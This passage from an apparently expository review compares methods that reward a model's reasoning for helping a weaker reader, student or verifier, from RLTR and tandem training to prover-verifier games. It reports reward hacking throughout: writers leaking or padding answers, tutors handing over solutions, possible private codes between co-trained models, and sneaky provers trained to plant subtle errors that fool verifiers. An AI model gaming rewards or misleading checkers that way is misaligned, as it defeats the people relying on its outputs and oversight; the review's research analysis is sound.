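| Llama-3.1-8B | Single answer | 24.8 | 50.0 | 45.0 |
| | Vote of 4 | 34.4 | 55.2 | 52.6 |
| | Vote of 16 | 51.2 | 58.6 | 59.2 |
| | Vote of 64 | 60.8 | 59.8 | 63.4 |

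For Qwen, the transfer reward raised single-answer accuracy by only 0.8 points over RLVR. The gain would be 0.2 points using the RLVR score in the comparison of reward weights, which is 76.8% instead of 76.2%. Accuracy when 64 samples voted on the answer rose by 2.0 points, or ten problems. Lee and colleagues' abstract gives this gain as 3.6 points, but that is the figure for 16 samples. RLTR also preserved more variety than RLVR. After RLTR, at least one of 64 samples was correct on 95.0% of problems, almost the same share as before training, whereas RLVR lowered it by three points.

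The reward for rescued mistakes may explain some of this. If RLVR makes a writer more likely to stick to one approach, the transfer reward may do the opposite, because it favours prefixes from which another model can still reach the right answer. This might also preserve alternative approaches in the writer's own samples.

The Llama writer's single answers were right 45.0% of the time, 5 points less than with RLVR, but its majority vote over 64 answers was 3.6 points better. Average accuracy can fall while majority-vote accuracy rises. Suppose one model always gets the first of two questions right and the second wrong. It scores 50% on both measures. Another model is right 45% of the time on each question, and its wrong answers are all different. Its average is lower, but with enough samples the correct answer wins the vote on both questions.

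Someone who asks the Llama model for a single answer is therefore better off with RLVR. One plausible reason is the low weight on the writer's own answer, since a writer that sets problems up well but finishes them carelessly still gets most of the reward. The researchers also sampled at a fairly random setting (a temperature of 1.0), which probably contributed to the untrained Llama's very low score. RLVR may have helped mainly by making the sampling less erratic, in which case its lead would shrink at a lower temperature.

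Lee and colleagues tested different reward weights only on the Qwen writer. With equal weights of 1.0, accuracy rose to 83.2% when voting over 16 samples, but was 82.0% over 64, slightly below RLVR's. With a transfer weight of only 0.1, accuracy over 64 samples was 81.2%. So the improvement at 64 samples appeared only when the writer's own answer had little weight in the reward. They compared the weights on the same 500 problems as the main test, so if this comparison guided their choice of weights, the main result will be slightly inflated.

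The researchers estimate that the reader's continuations add 7.2% to the computation per training step. RLTR reached 76.2% accuracy after 40 steps, while RLVR needed 100, so RLTR used 57% less computation in total to get there. The estimate assumes that generating the writer's own text takes the same computation under both methods, so the 7.2% figure would be too low if RLTR led to longer solutions. RLTR may learn faster simply because it provides a signal on questions where an outcome reward gives none. One could test whether a separate reader matters by having a copy of the writer continue the writer's prefixes and checking whether the writer learns equally fast.

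### Whether the reasoning is more interpretable

Lee and colleagues argue that their reward encourages reasoning that is "stable, interpretable, and genuinely generalizable". They have a reasonable case for "stable", because the majority votes improved with both writers, but a much weaker one for "interpretable". No person read the reasoning as part of the study, and most of the reported benefits are improvements in the writer's own answers.

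The reader finished more problems from RLTR prefixes than from RLVR prefixes at every cut from 10% to 90% of the text, including cuts earlier than any in training. This is the direct evidence about explanations, and as a before-and-after comparison from one starting model, it avoids most of the problems of comparing released models. But Qwen2.5-3B was both the training reader and the test reader. A writer that had learned to suit only that model would get the same result, so the finding doesn't establish that the text works for new readers.

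The only examples are two solutions to the same double-sum problem, one from each trained writer. The RLVR solution contains the slip in notation described earlier. Otherwise, both solutions replace $j+k$ with $n$, count the $n-1$ pairs for each $n$, and split the result into two known series. The RLTR solution uses ordinary sentences while the RLVR solution uses numbered headings, but one pair of solutions can't show whether that difference is typical or helps anyone.

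### What stops the writer from giving the answer away

The reward formula does not discourage a writer from stating its answer early. Suppose a writer solves a problem in 300 tokens and states the answer at token 290. Even the latest cut, at token 270, leaves the answer out. If the writer adds 700 tokens of checking and repetition, the text is 1,000 tokens long, and even the earliest cut, at token 300, comes after the answer, so the reader only has to copy it. The explanation is no better, but the writer receives the transfer reward whenever its answer is right.

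In this extreme case the transfer reward equals the outcome reward, because the reader is right whenever the writer is. The strategy increases reward most on problems that are too hard for the reader to finish unaided, which are also the ones where a good explanation would be most valuable. The researchers allowed up to 8,192 tokens per output and did not penalise length, so padding within that limit did not reduce the reward.

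Averaged over many cuts, the transfer reward is close to first-order transfer utility, so it has the same weakness. Lee and colleagues do not report a check like the second-order score that Roytburg and colleagues suggested for this purpose. They did not remove stated answers from the prefixes or measure where in the text the answers first appeared.

A writer can earn the transfer reward without putting the answer in the prefix. When Cheng and colleagues let readers continue reasoning from a prefix, as the transfer reward does, most first successes on AIME came before the answer had appeared. But nobody had trained those writers to help a reader. Reinforcement learning favours whatever raises the reward, and reasoning models already often write a solution quickly and then go over it again, a habit that training could strengthen. RLTR's advantage at the 10% to 30% cuts could mean that the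 writer had learned to set problems up more clearly, or just that it had learned to finish them sooner.

Developers could cut each text at the random point or just before the correct answer first appears, whichever comes first. A writer that gave the answer early would then leave the reader less text to work from. This is easy to automate for numerical answers, but it would sometimes cut too soon because the same number had appeared for another reason. A writer might also learn to disguise the answer, for example by writing 408 as 409 − 1.

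*Boosting LLM Exploration via Weak-Model Guidance in RLVR* (2026) describes a similar hazard in the reverse arrangement, where the model in training completes prefixes by weaker models. If the prefix is too long, the trained model may skip the reasoning and just output the answer. The paper proposes cutting the prefix just before the largest step-to-step drop in the trained model's entropy, a measure of its uncertainty about the next token. This uncertainty is high at the start of an unfamiliar prefix and falls as the model adapts. A transfer reward could use the reader's uncertainty in the same way, though a sharp drop might come from a good explanation as well as from a leaked answer.

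### Taking turns within one solution

Involving the reader from the beginning also makes padding less useful. West, Anderson and colleagues (2025) developed this idea from earlier work on chess in *Tandem Training for Language Models*, a few months before RLTR. They call a writer intelligible to a weaker model if that model can take over at random points without making the solution fail. During training, the writer and the weaker reader, whose weights stay fixed, write each solution together. A coin flip decides which model writes each new word, and the pair succeeds only if the final answer is right.

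West and colleagues' writer was a version of Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. It had learned from that dataset to repeat each calculation inside double angle brackets, a notation that the reader, a general chat version of the same model, did not use. Before training, 99% of the writer's answers contained this notation. Within 20 updates none did, even when the writer worked alone. When they trained the writer on its own solutions instead, 99% of its answers still contained the notation. With readers prompted in German, French, Bulgarian or Serbian, the writer switched to the reader's language.

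The writer's accuracy fell from 39% to 33% over the same 20 updates, compared with 24% for the reader. Accuracy also fell in the run without a reader, from 40% to 34%, so rewarding the writer for being understood may not have caused the drop. West and colleagues blame their simple training method, which discarded every failed solution.

A bigger problem for interpreting the result is that the method also trained the writer on the reader's words in successful solutions, so some of the change in notation and language could be imitation rather than an adjustment to what the reader could continue.

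Jiao, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, removed this confound by applying the training signal only to the writer's words. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on competition mathematics with GRPO and used a frozen copy from before training as the reader. They then had the two models alternate whole reasoning steps and counted a problem as solved if at least one of four attempts was right.

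| Training | Writer alone (%) | Writer and reader together (%) | Share of solo score kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 55.6 | 52.4 | 94.3 |
| GRPO with a strong penalty for differing from the reader | 50.2 | 49.2 | 98.0 |
| Tandem | 54.9 | 54.7 | 99.8 |

The tandem writer lost almost no accuracy when the reader took over half the steps, and it was about as accurate as the GRPO writer when working alone. Their joint scores differ by only 2.3 points, but the difference was statistically significant in a test on three of the four benchmarks. It was smaller, though in the same direction, when a coin flip decided who wrote each step. The penalty in the middle row pulls the writer's token probabilities towards the reader's, and at that strength it lowered solo accuracy by more than 5 points, so writing text that a reader can continue is evidently different from imitating the reader.

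The style changed too. GRPO increased the use of headings, bold labels and horizontal rules, while tandem training increased phrases that connect one step to the next. Some of these phrases, such as "This gives", became rarer under GRPO than in the reader's own text but stayed close to the reader's rate under tandem training. The tandem writer's text was also 8.6% less surprising per token to the reader than the GRPO writer's. Almost all of the improvement was in steps that depend on earlier text, such as "So L=3 works". But at step 120, where the researchers had selected the tandem writer, the GRPO writer's text was slightly less surprising still, so shorter training might account for some of the difference.

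Sharing the text creates new ways to cheat. If the models could change places only at the end of a sentence, a writer could keep control by never ending one. Jiao and colleagues instead allowed a switch at each new word, because it is hard to write fluently without starting new words. A long formula may contain no spaces, so they added another coin flip after 32 tokens without a new word. The writer can still mention the answer early, but it can't work the problem out alone first, because the reader supplies about half of the words from the start.

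Running two models also takes longer. Tandem training took 9.4 hours to reach its selected version, compared with 7.8 for GRPO, even though the tandem version came from an earlier step. Jiao and colleagues add that joint success doesn't prove that the reader understands the writer. The models may be dividing the work, correcting each other's errors or reasoning partly independently. The researchers tested the writer with its training partner, so their result shares RLTR's main limitation.

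Keeping the reader fixed is important in all these methods. West and colleagues warn that if the writer and reader learned together, they could develop a private code that would raise their joint score while making the text less useful to everyone else. They propose varying the reader's ability, style and language during training, and Jiao and colleagues suggest using a pool of different readers. Either would make it harder for the writer to succeed by learning one model's habits.

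### Paying only for the partner's answer

RLTR gives the writer's own answer a small weight, and *Allspark* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removes that answer from the reward. The writer and a frozen copy of the same model take turns adding to one chain of thought. The copy goes first and writes up to 128 tokens. Later turns can be up to 256 tokens long, and the copy always writes the final answer. The writer's reward depends on that answer, and training changes only the writer's contributions to the reasoning.

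A contribution can earn the reward without solving the problem. In one example, a larger model working alone had got the area of an octagon inside a square wrong. After training, the small writer pointed out in its turn that cutting off the square's corners forms the octagon, and the larger model then correctly wrote 729 − 162 = 567. An explanation should give this sort of help, but this is a selected example, and the writer would have earned the same reward by stating 567.

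Paired with its training partner, a frozen Qwen3-1.7B, the Allspark writer reached 89.8% accuracy in mathematics and 75.0% in logical reasoning. A writer trained with an ordinary outcome reward reached 88.2% and 71.8% with the same partner. With only 128 questions in each subject, the gaps amount to about two and four questions, and Liang and colleagues had used the same questions to choose which version of the Allspark writer to keep. The comparison is too small to show that rewarding a writer only for its partner's answer makes it a better partner. Pairings with stronger models and other model families test the method more demandingly.

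In a larger experiment, with a writer of 276 billion parameters, Liang and colleagues also penalized length during the second half of training. They deducted 0.15 from the reward for every 5,000 reasoning tokens beyond the first 5,000, up to a maximum of 0.30. This penalty would discourage a writer from adding thousands of tokens of padding after an early answer, but not from adding the 700 tokens in the example above. A stricter penalty might also lead the writer to omit routine steps that a weaker reader needs.

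## Rewarding explanations that help a student model

A writer model that is rewarded when a reader succeeds can cheat by working out the answer and slipping it into the text early. Cetin and colleagues at Sakana AI instead gave their writer, called the teacher, both the question and its worked solution from the start, and had it write the reasoning that connects them. Another model, the student, reads the result, and the student's token probabilities determine the teacher's reward.

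A teacher that is given the solution can learn from problems it could never solve itself, where an outcome reward would give it no signal. Because developers use many reasoning models mainly to write text for distillation, it also makes sense to train a teacher directly on how its text affects a student.

### The solution term and the step penalty

Let $p_k$ be the probability that the student assigns to the $k$-th token of the correct solution after reading the question and the explanation. The solution term is the average of the log probabilities plus a small multiple of the lowest one:

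$$r_{\text{solution}} = \operatorname{avg}_k(\log p_k) + \alpha \min_k(\log p_k)$$

The step penalty applies to the explanation itself. At each of its tokens, the researchers compare the teacher's prediction, made with the solution in view, with the student's prediction from the question and the explanation so far. The gap $d_j$ at token $j$ is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is large where the teacher favours a token that the student would find improbable. The penalty and the total reward are

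$$r_{\text{steps}} = \operatorname{avg}_j(d_j) + \alpha \max_j(d_j), \qquad r = r_{\text{solution}} - \lambda\, r_{\text{steps}}$$

with $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\lambda = 3$.

Suppose the question is 17 × 24 and the solution consists of two tokens, "Answer:" and "408". One explanation works out the product in three steps, 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68 and 340 + 68. Another repeats "Answer: 408". To keep the arithmetic short, we count each step as one token and assume the teacher assigns probability 1 to every token it writes, so $d_j$ is minus the log of the student's probability.

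| | Works it out | Repeats the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Student's probabilities for the solution, after reading | 0.9, 0.8 | 0.99, 0.99 |
| Solution term | −0.17 | −0.01 |
| Student's probabilities for the explanation's own tokens | 0.5, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.1, 0.05 |
| Step penalty, before multiplying by 3 | 0.39 | 2.68 |
| Total reward | −1.33 | −8.05 |

Repeating the solution scores highest on the solution term, because text is most predictable when the student has just seen it. But it incurs a large step penalty, because the student gives "408" a low probability straight after the question. The penalty would be small if "408" came after "340 + 68". An explanation can therefore state the answer without a large penalty only once the reasoning has made it likely. RLTR's transfer reward has no similar penalty for stating the answer too early.

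The minimum and maximum hardly matter in this example, but they do in long texts. In an explanation of 5,000 tokens, a single leap to a token with a probability of one in a million adds only 0.003 to the average divergence. The maximum adds another 0.138, an amount that doesn't shrink when the teacher writes more.

One weakness is that the penalty can apply to a good idea as well as to a leaked answer. A geometry proof may depend on an extra line that few readers would think of drawing, and the student model would also assign that step a low probability. Rewarding explanations made of steps the student finds likely might therefore discourage the one surprising step that a hard problem needs.

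### A 7B teacher against a far larger one

The researchers used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the teacher. They briefly fine-tuned it on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning to teach it the format, then trained it for 125 steps with GRPO on just under 17,000 mathematics and coding problems, with 64 explanations per question. Another 7B Qwen model acted as the student in the reward. The trained teacher then explained the same problems, and the researchers fine-tuned new students on its unedited explanations, placing each one before the solution like a chain of thought.

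The main comparison was with Bespoke, a dataset that covers the same questions. Its reasoning came from R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, and was then cleaned up by other models. The table shows the percentage of test problems that students solved by themselves. Two rows come from teachers trained without part of the reward.

| Student | Text it learned from | AIME 2024 | MATH 500 | GPQA Diamond | Average |
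|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | None | 10.0 | 74.2 | 33.3 | 39.17 |
| 7B | R1's reasoning | 20.0 | 82.0 | 37.8 | 46.60 |
| 7B | Teacher, full reward | 23.3 | 82.8 | 42.4 | 49.50 |
| 7B | Teacher, no minimum or maximum | 23.3 | 79.0 | 40.0 | 47.43 |
| 7B | Teacher, no step penalty | 6.7 | 63.8 | 31.8 | 34.10 |
| 32B | None | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 | 53.23 |
| 32B | R1's reasoning | 63.3 | 93.0 | 58.1 | 71.47 |
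| 32B | Teacher, full reward | 66.7 | 93.4 | 59.6 | 73.23 |

The leads over R1's text are small. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points on that test and 1.1 points in the average. The 32B student led by one problem on AIME, two on MATH and three on GPQA, and each student answered each question only once. The 7B student's lead is somewhat firmer, at one, four and nine problems on the same tests. On LiveCodeBench, a set of coding problems, the 7B student did slightly worse than the student of R1 (34.6% against 36.1%). With only 1,000 training examples, the small teacher's lead was wider, at 47.43 against 42.37 for 7B students and 71.37 against 65.60 for 32B students. Read cautiously, these results suggest that the small teacher's text was at least as useful as R1's, and probably more useful when there was little of it.

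R1 also contributed to the small teacher's success. The warm-up examples came from its reasoning, and the student used to compute the reward was the 7B model that Bespoke's makers had already trained on R1's text. The step penalty therefore pushed the teacher towards a style that came partly from R1.

The ablations are stronger evidence than the comparison with R1. Without the step penalty, the teacher learned to copy the solution into its explanation, as in the toy example, and its students scored five points below a model with no extra training. Evidently, a text can raise a reader's probability of the right answer without being worth learning from. Without the minimum and maximum, explanations grew to almost twice the length of R1's and kept restating the same steps. The students lost two points but still scored higher than R1's students.

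Cetin and colleagues also compared their teacher with a 7B model trained on an ordinary outcome reward. They used each teacher's text to prepare a fresh 7B model for outcome-based reinforcement learning. The final average was 50.53 with the student-rewarded teacher and 38.60 with the outcome-rewarded one, which is below the 40.77 that the model reached with no preparatory text. Rewriting the outcome-rewarded teacher's text with GPT-4.1-mini raised the result to 43.93, so part of the problem was presentation. The comparison is only suggestive about how outcome rewards affect explanations, because the student-rewarded teacher saw the solutions and had a warm-up on R1's reasoning, while the outcome-rewarded teacher apparently had neither.

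### Helping with one problem and preparing for the next

The reward and the test measure different kinds of help. During the teacher's training, the student's weights stay fixed, and the reward measures how well the student predicts the solution to a problem while it can see the explanation for that problem. In the test, the student has been fine-tuned and works on new problems without an explanation. An explanation can easily help in one of these settings and not the other. For example, "Use Heron's formula with sides 13, 14 and 15" will help a reader find the area of that triangle, but may leave the reader no better at deciding when to use the formula.

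Cetin and colleagues tested whether the reward predicts the second kind of help. They had the teacher write 16 explanations for each question before its reinforcement learning. They ranked each question's explanations by reward, put the top-ranked ones into one dataset, the second-ranked into another and so on, and trained a student on each dataset. The correlation between a dataset's rank and its student's score was above 0.89. Each dataset averages over thousands of questions, which removes most of the noise, so the reward would be a much weaker guide to any single explanation. The top-ranked dataset also produced about 90% of the improvement that R1's text had given. Much of the teaching ability was therefore present before reinforcement learning, and selecting the explanations with the highest reward was enough to obtain it.

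Training can also reward a teacher model directly for what a student model learns. In *RoDeL*, Yan, Mao and colleagues (2026) had a teacher read a document and answer practice questions about it. They trained a small set of additional weights on those answers and attached it to a student, which answered other questions without seeing the document. The student's score was the teacher's reward. With a 4-billion-parameter model and 270 training documents, the version that updates the teacher and student in the same step beat the best existing method by 9.6 points on new documents from the training datasets and by 3.5 points on eight other datasets.

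This makes training reward what the developer wants, but it requires a miniature training run for every set of answers. The teacher's text also conveys facts from documents, not how to reason. The student was learning alongside the teacher, an arrangement that West and colleagues warned could lead to a private code. Yan and colleagues tested the pair on new documents but did not report how well the teacher's text worked for a student that had not trained with that teacher.

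### The cost of knowing the answer

A teacher that has the solution in its prompt reconstructs steps that lead to it. One of Cetin and colleagues' sample explanations begins "Okay, so I need to find the range of the function", although the range is already in the prompt. Such an explanation may be correct and effective, but it isn't a record of how anyone found the solution. This does little harm if the explanation is only used to teach, but it would mislead an engineer who read it to learn how a model solves problems.

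Some evidence suggests that showing a model the correct solution can also make it a worse teacher. A model searching for a solution tries things, doubts them and turns back, and a student may need those habits on new problems. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) reports that showing a model the correct solution suppresses expressions of uncertainty in its reasoning, and links this to poorer reasoning in the models that learn from it. Asking for a full solution from scratch, with the uncertainty left in, partly restored the lost behaviour.

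*Tailoring Teaching to Aptitude* (2026) trained a 1.7B model to imitate a teacher that had privileged information. The model's answers became shorter and less tentative, but its average accuracy on AIME 2024 never improved, and the share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts soon fell. Training it to move away from the teacher helped briefly, but then the model began to ramble, so hesitation is not valuable in itself.

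How much information the teacher has may matter. *One Student, Many Teachers* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies a kind of distillation in which the student writes and the teacher, a copy of the same model with extra information, provides a target for each token. When the teacher was given only the correct answer, a 1.7B student improved from 16.4% to 20.6% in mathematics and from 29.3% to 30.3% in science. When the teacher was given demonstrations, the mathematics score reached 67.0%, although tool use got worse. Ma and colleagues argue that a model given only the answer makes up a derivation that ends in that answer. Their measurements are also consistent with another explanation, that the teacher with the answer gave high probability to nearly the same next tokens as the student, so its targets gave the student little to learn from.

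Cetin and colleagues' teacher has an advantage on both counts. It sees a full worked solution, and the step penalty keeps its explanation close to what the student might have written without seeing the solution, including any doubts. This may be why its explanations were 39% longer than R1's edited reasoning and often contained additional checks. Neither safeguard guarantees valid steps. *HEAL* (2026) also has a teacher write reasoning with the answer in view. It filters out suspected shortcuts, yet still lists plausible but invalid rationalisations among its limitations.

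### ExPO, where the writer is its own student

*ExPO* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains a model on its own explanations instead of using a separate student. The model sees a question and its final answer, writes an explanation, and then trains to produce that explanation and answer from the question alone. The paper adds this objective to GRPO as an extra term, so the model has something to learn from even when all its attempts fail.

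They argue that a good training example should be one the model is already likely to produce and should raise the model's probability of the correct answer. These criteria closely resemble the step penalty and the solution term, except that both apply to the writer itself.

A short proof supports the second criterion. Suppose a model is equally likely to write either of two chains of thought, and it reaches the right answer 90% of the time after one and 10% of the time after the other. Its overall accuracy is 50%, and nine in ten of its correct attempts use the better chain. Drawing chains in those proportions gives an expected accuracy of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. The proof assumes that a model shown the answer will choose chains in exactly these proportions. A real model might instead write a justification that it would never have produced without seeing the answer.

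ExPO improved on GRPO most where the model produced few correct answers to reinforce. On the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, a 3B Qwen model solved 23% of problems in at least one of four attempts after ExPO, against 2% after plain GRPO. Replacing the model's own explanations with solutions by human experts lowered ExPO's figure to 12%. Over the whole MATH test set, ExPO beat GRPO by 18.4 points with the 3B model and by 5.1 points with a 7B model that could already solve most of the problems.

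Expert text gave the weaker result even though the experts' solutions were correct and often elegant. For 9!/8!, the expert writes out one fraction and cancels it, while the model defines a factorial, writes 9! as 9 × 8!, and then divides. A text that a mathematician would prefer can be poor training material for a small model. However, expert text did better in one of eight related comparisons that used preference training.

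An example that Zhou and colleagues print in favour of the method also shows a drawback of giving the model the answer. A box holds three cards that are black on both sides, one that is black and red, and two that are red on both sides. Someone draws a card and sees a red side, and the model must find the probability that the other side is red. Without the answer, the model counts five red sides, wrongly assigns all five to the double-red cards and answers 1. When shown the correct answer of 4/5, it rightly assigns four of the five to those cards. But it also writes that the box has six sides, when it has twelve, and uses that number to calculate an irrelevant probability of 5/6. The explanation still reaches 4/5, and the model then trains on all of it.

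ExPO neither rewards nor tests an explanation's usefulness to anyone other than the model being trained. If that model had drifted into private shorthand, explanations in that shorthand would still be likely outputs for it and would still qualify as good training examples.

### Tutors that train on simulated students

Researchers have applied the same idea to tutoring, where the explanation is a conversation. *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (2025) collected several candidate tutor replies for each turn of a dialogue. A simulated student predicted which replies would lead to a correct next response from the student, and GPT-4o graded the replies for teaching quality. An 8B tutor model was then trained to prefer the better replies. With the trained tutor, the simulated student's next response was correct significantly more often. But a student who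 responds correctly may just be repeating what the tutor said, so later work scores whole conversations.

In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train a 7B tutor, rewarding it according to how often a simulated student, Llama-3.1-8B, could solve the problem after their conversation. They subtracted a penalty whenever a judge model found that the tutor had given away the solution or taught badly.

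| Tutor | Rise in student's solve rate (points) | Conversations that leaked the solution (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3 |
| No penalty | 36.2 | 89.5 |
| Penalty of 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6 |
| Penalty of 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4 |

The student was tested on the same problem with the conversation still in its context, so without the penalty, the easiest way to raise its score was to tell it the answer.

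Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, changed the test. Their student attempts a variant of the problem with new numbers or a new story. It can see its own messages from the conversation, but a placeholder replaces everything the tutor wrote. If the student solves a share $b$ of its attempts at the variant before tutoring and a larger share $a$ afterwards, the gain is

$$\frac{a - b}{1 - b}$$

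so a rise from 20% to 40% counts as 0.25. A conversation earns this reward, less a discount for long-windedness, only if a judge model finds that the tutor made no factual errors and did not hand over the solution.

That last condition was still needed even with the new test. A 4B tutor trained without the two conditions gave away the solution in 61% of conversations, compared with 31% for the full method, and its student's gain was almost the same (0.23 against 0.25). The student could copy the tutor's method into its own messages, where the masking did not remove it. Giving away the solution no longer earned more reward than teaching, but it didn't reduce the reward either, so training did not discourage it. The ablation covers one model size, with one run of each variant.

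The full method changed how tutors teach. A separately trained scoring model scored the 27B tutor's replies above those of human teachers 89% of the time on one set of dialogues, up from 82% before training, though on another set the figure fell from 84% to 82%. Requests for the student to justify a step rose from 9% to 22% of the tutor's moves. The tutor stopped setting independent work, presumably because the reward doesn't count benefits that come after the conversation ends.

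All these rewards depend on the quality of the simulated student. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that if the student is easy to exploit, training will reward the wrong behaviour without anyone noticing. A more realistic student may help. In a small chess experiment, *StudentSim* (2026) trained one tutor against a model built to respond as students do and another against GPT-5.4 playing a student. Competitive players, who did not know which tutor had written which advice, rated the first tutor's advice higher for accuracy, teaching quality and fit to the student. The experiment did not measure whether the advice improved anyone's chess.

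## Rewarding solutions that a weaker model can check

Unlike a fixed simulated student, the reader in a prover-verifier game is trained along with the writer, so it can learn to resist a writer that exploits it. The writer, called the prover, produces a solution, and a weaker reader, the verifier, judges whether it is correct. Wrong solutions that the verifier accepts become training material for the next verifier.

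Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) used such a game in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* to make solutions to school arithmetic problems easier to check. This is the main case where researchers trained a writer against a model reader and then had people check its solutions. In their experiments, the chain of thought is also the solution that readers see.

### Completeness and soundness

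The idea comes from the theory of interactive proofs, which studies how a limited but trustworthy verifier can learn the truth from a powerful prover it can't trust. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) turned it into a way of training neural networks. A verifier is complete if some prover can convince it of every true claim, and sound if no prover can convince it of a false one.

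Kirchner and colleagues adapt both definitions to written solutions. Let $c(x,z)$ be 1 if solution $z$ to problem $x$ ends in the right answer and 0 otherwise, and let $v(x,z)$ be the verifier's score, from 0 (reject) to 1 (accept). For a helpful prover $h$, the two conditions are

$$\text{Completeness:}\quad c(x, h(x)) = v(x, h(x)) = 1 \quad \text{for every problem } x$$

$$\text{Soundness:}\quad c(x, s(x)) = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; v(x, s(x)) = 0 \quad \text{for every problem } x \text{ and every prover } s$$

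In the soundness condition, $s$ ranges over provers of the same kind as $h$. Real models can only approximate both conditions, so the researchers look for a helpful prover that is usually right and a verifier that is hard to fool.

Each condition is easy to meet alone, since a verifier can avoid rejecting correct solutions by accepting everything and avoid accepting wrong ones by rejecting everything. If the verifier saw only a helpful prover's work, most of it would be correct, and accepting everything would be a good strategy. The sneaky prover makes that strategy fail because it is rewarded for wrong solutions that the verifier accepts.

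Anil and colleagues demonstrated the difference with small images, each containing a red or a blue plus sign. The verifier could see only part of an image, and the prover told it where to look. They trained one verifier with a prover that always argued for the truth and another with a prover that always argued for the same colour, even when the image showed the other one. They then froze both verifiers and trained new provers to fool them. The first verifier accepted every false claim and the second rejected them all.

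### How the rounds work

Kirchner and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family. Their main verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. They used half of their training problems for the verifier and half for the prover, and knew the correct answer to every problem. Each round had two phases:

1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones for the same question. Its examples come from the starting model and from the provers of all earlier rounds.
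2. The prover trains by reinforcement learning against that verifier. It is a single model, and its prompt assigns it the helpful or the sneaky role at random. The sneaky prompt tells it to introduce a subtle flaw that changes the answer.

Both models go back to their starting weights before the next round, so only the collection of solutions carries over.

The reward depends on $V'$, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for the batch of solutions to the same question:

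$$R = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the solution fits the role} \\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and it does not} \\ -1 & \text{if } V' \le 0 \end{cases}$$

A correct solution fits the helpful role and an incorrect one fits the sneaky role. The table applies the formula to four invented solutions.

| Solution | $V'$ | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|
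| Correct and easy to check | +1.0 | +1.0 | −1.0 |
| Wrong but fairly convincing | +0.4 | −0.4 | +0.4 |
| Correct but hard to follow | −0.4 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Obviously wrong | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |

In the helpful role, a correct solution that is hard to follow gets a lower reward than a wrong one that is fairly convincing. Kirchner and colleagues designed the reward this way to prioritize convincing the verifier over getting the right answer. They also tried a stricter reward, which equals the verifier's score when the solution fits the role and a fixed low value otherwise, but with it the verifier did not become steadily harder to fool.

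They suspect that the stricter reward let the two roles drift into different styles. A verifier could then spot the sneaky prover by its style without checking any arithmetic. With the stricter reward, a very small classifier could tell throughout training which role had written a solution. With the main reward, the classifier could tell easily at the end of the first round but did hardly better than chance in the last.

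### Whether the verifier becomes harder to fool

To test the verifiers, Kirchner and colleagues trained separate provers that played only the sneaky role, using three different rewards. Verifiers from later rounds generally took longer to exploit. A verifier a hundredth of the prover's size withstood all three attacks for 8,000 steps from round 2 onwards. Two of the attacks kept succeeding until round 4 when the verifier was a thousandth of the prover's size. These attacks are limited, and the researchers acknowledge that there is no simple way to test a verifier against every possible prover.

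Experiments with fixed verifiers suggest that retraining the verifier matters. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) describes a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier that had done well on a fixed set of answers. After about 450 iterations of reinforcement learning against it, its rewards had risen far above those based on GPT-4o's judgements, and the training run eventually collapsed. A stronger verifier postpones the problem. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model trained against GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200, while one trained against GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end. However, a stronger panel of judges still rejected some of the points that GPT-OSS-120B had credited.

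The verifier also has to be weaker than the prover, but not too much weaker. With a verifier a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, training became unstable and the prover wrote nonsense. For example, when asked for the age of someone's father, it computed "3*5" as 190 dollars. With a verifier as large as the prover, the prover became accurate but hard to read, and the verifier did not get more robust. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause, but they suggest that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself.

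The sneaky prover's errors changed as the verifiers improved. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. A first-round sneaky solution calculates 5 × 9 as 36, which a reader can catch from that line alone. A third-round solution says that Shawna is 3 × 5 = 15 and her father 5 × 15 = 75. Its arithmetic is right, and only a reader who goes back to the question will see that it used the wrong multiplier. Such solutions could be useful for training models to find errors, but a model that writes them is also practised at misleading readers. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) point out in *Neural Interactive Proofs* that all these games carry this risk.

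### What happened when people checked the solutions

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues also trained a prover with an outcome reward alone. Its solutions grew longer because it began solving each problem in several ways. Late in training, they were largely unintelligible, though the answers were still right. People who checked the solutions became slower and less accurate. They made nearly twice as many errors as with less optimised solutions, according to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

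In the main human study, 75 people judged whether solutions were correct. They had 45 seconds per solution and could not use a calculator or scratch paper. The solutions came from the starting model, two stages of the outcome-reward run, and the helpful prover at the end of each round. The researchers assigned solutions at random, balanced correct and incorrect ones, and collected 15,983 judgements. They left out four people who did no better than chance.

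People judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and quickly in later rounds. By the end, they did as well as they had with the starting model's solutions, although the prover now solved far more problems. These were new readers, since no person had taken part in the training. A reward from a small model had evidently kept the text usable for them, while an outcome reward had not.

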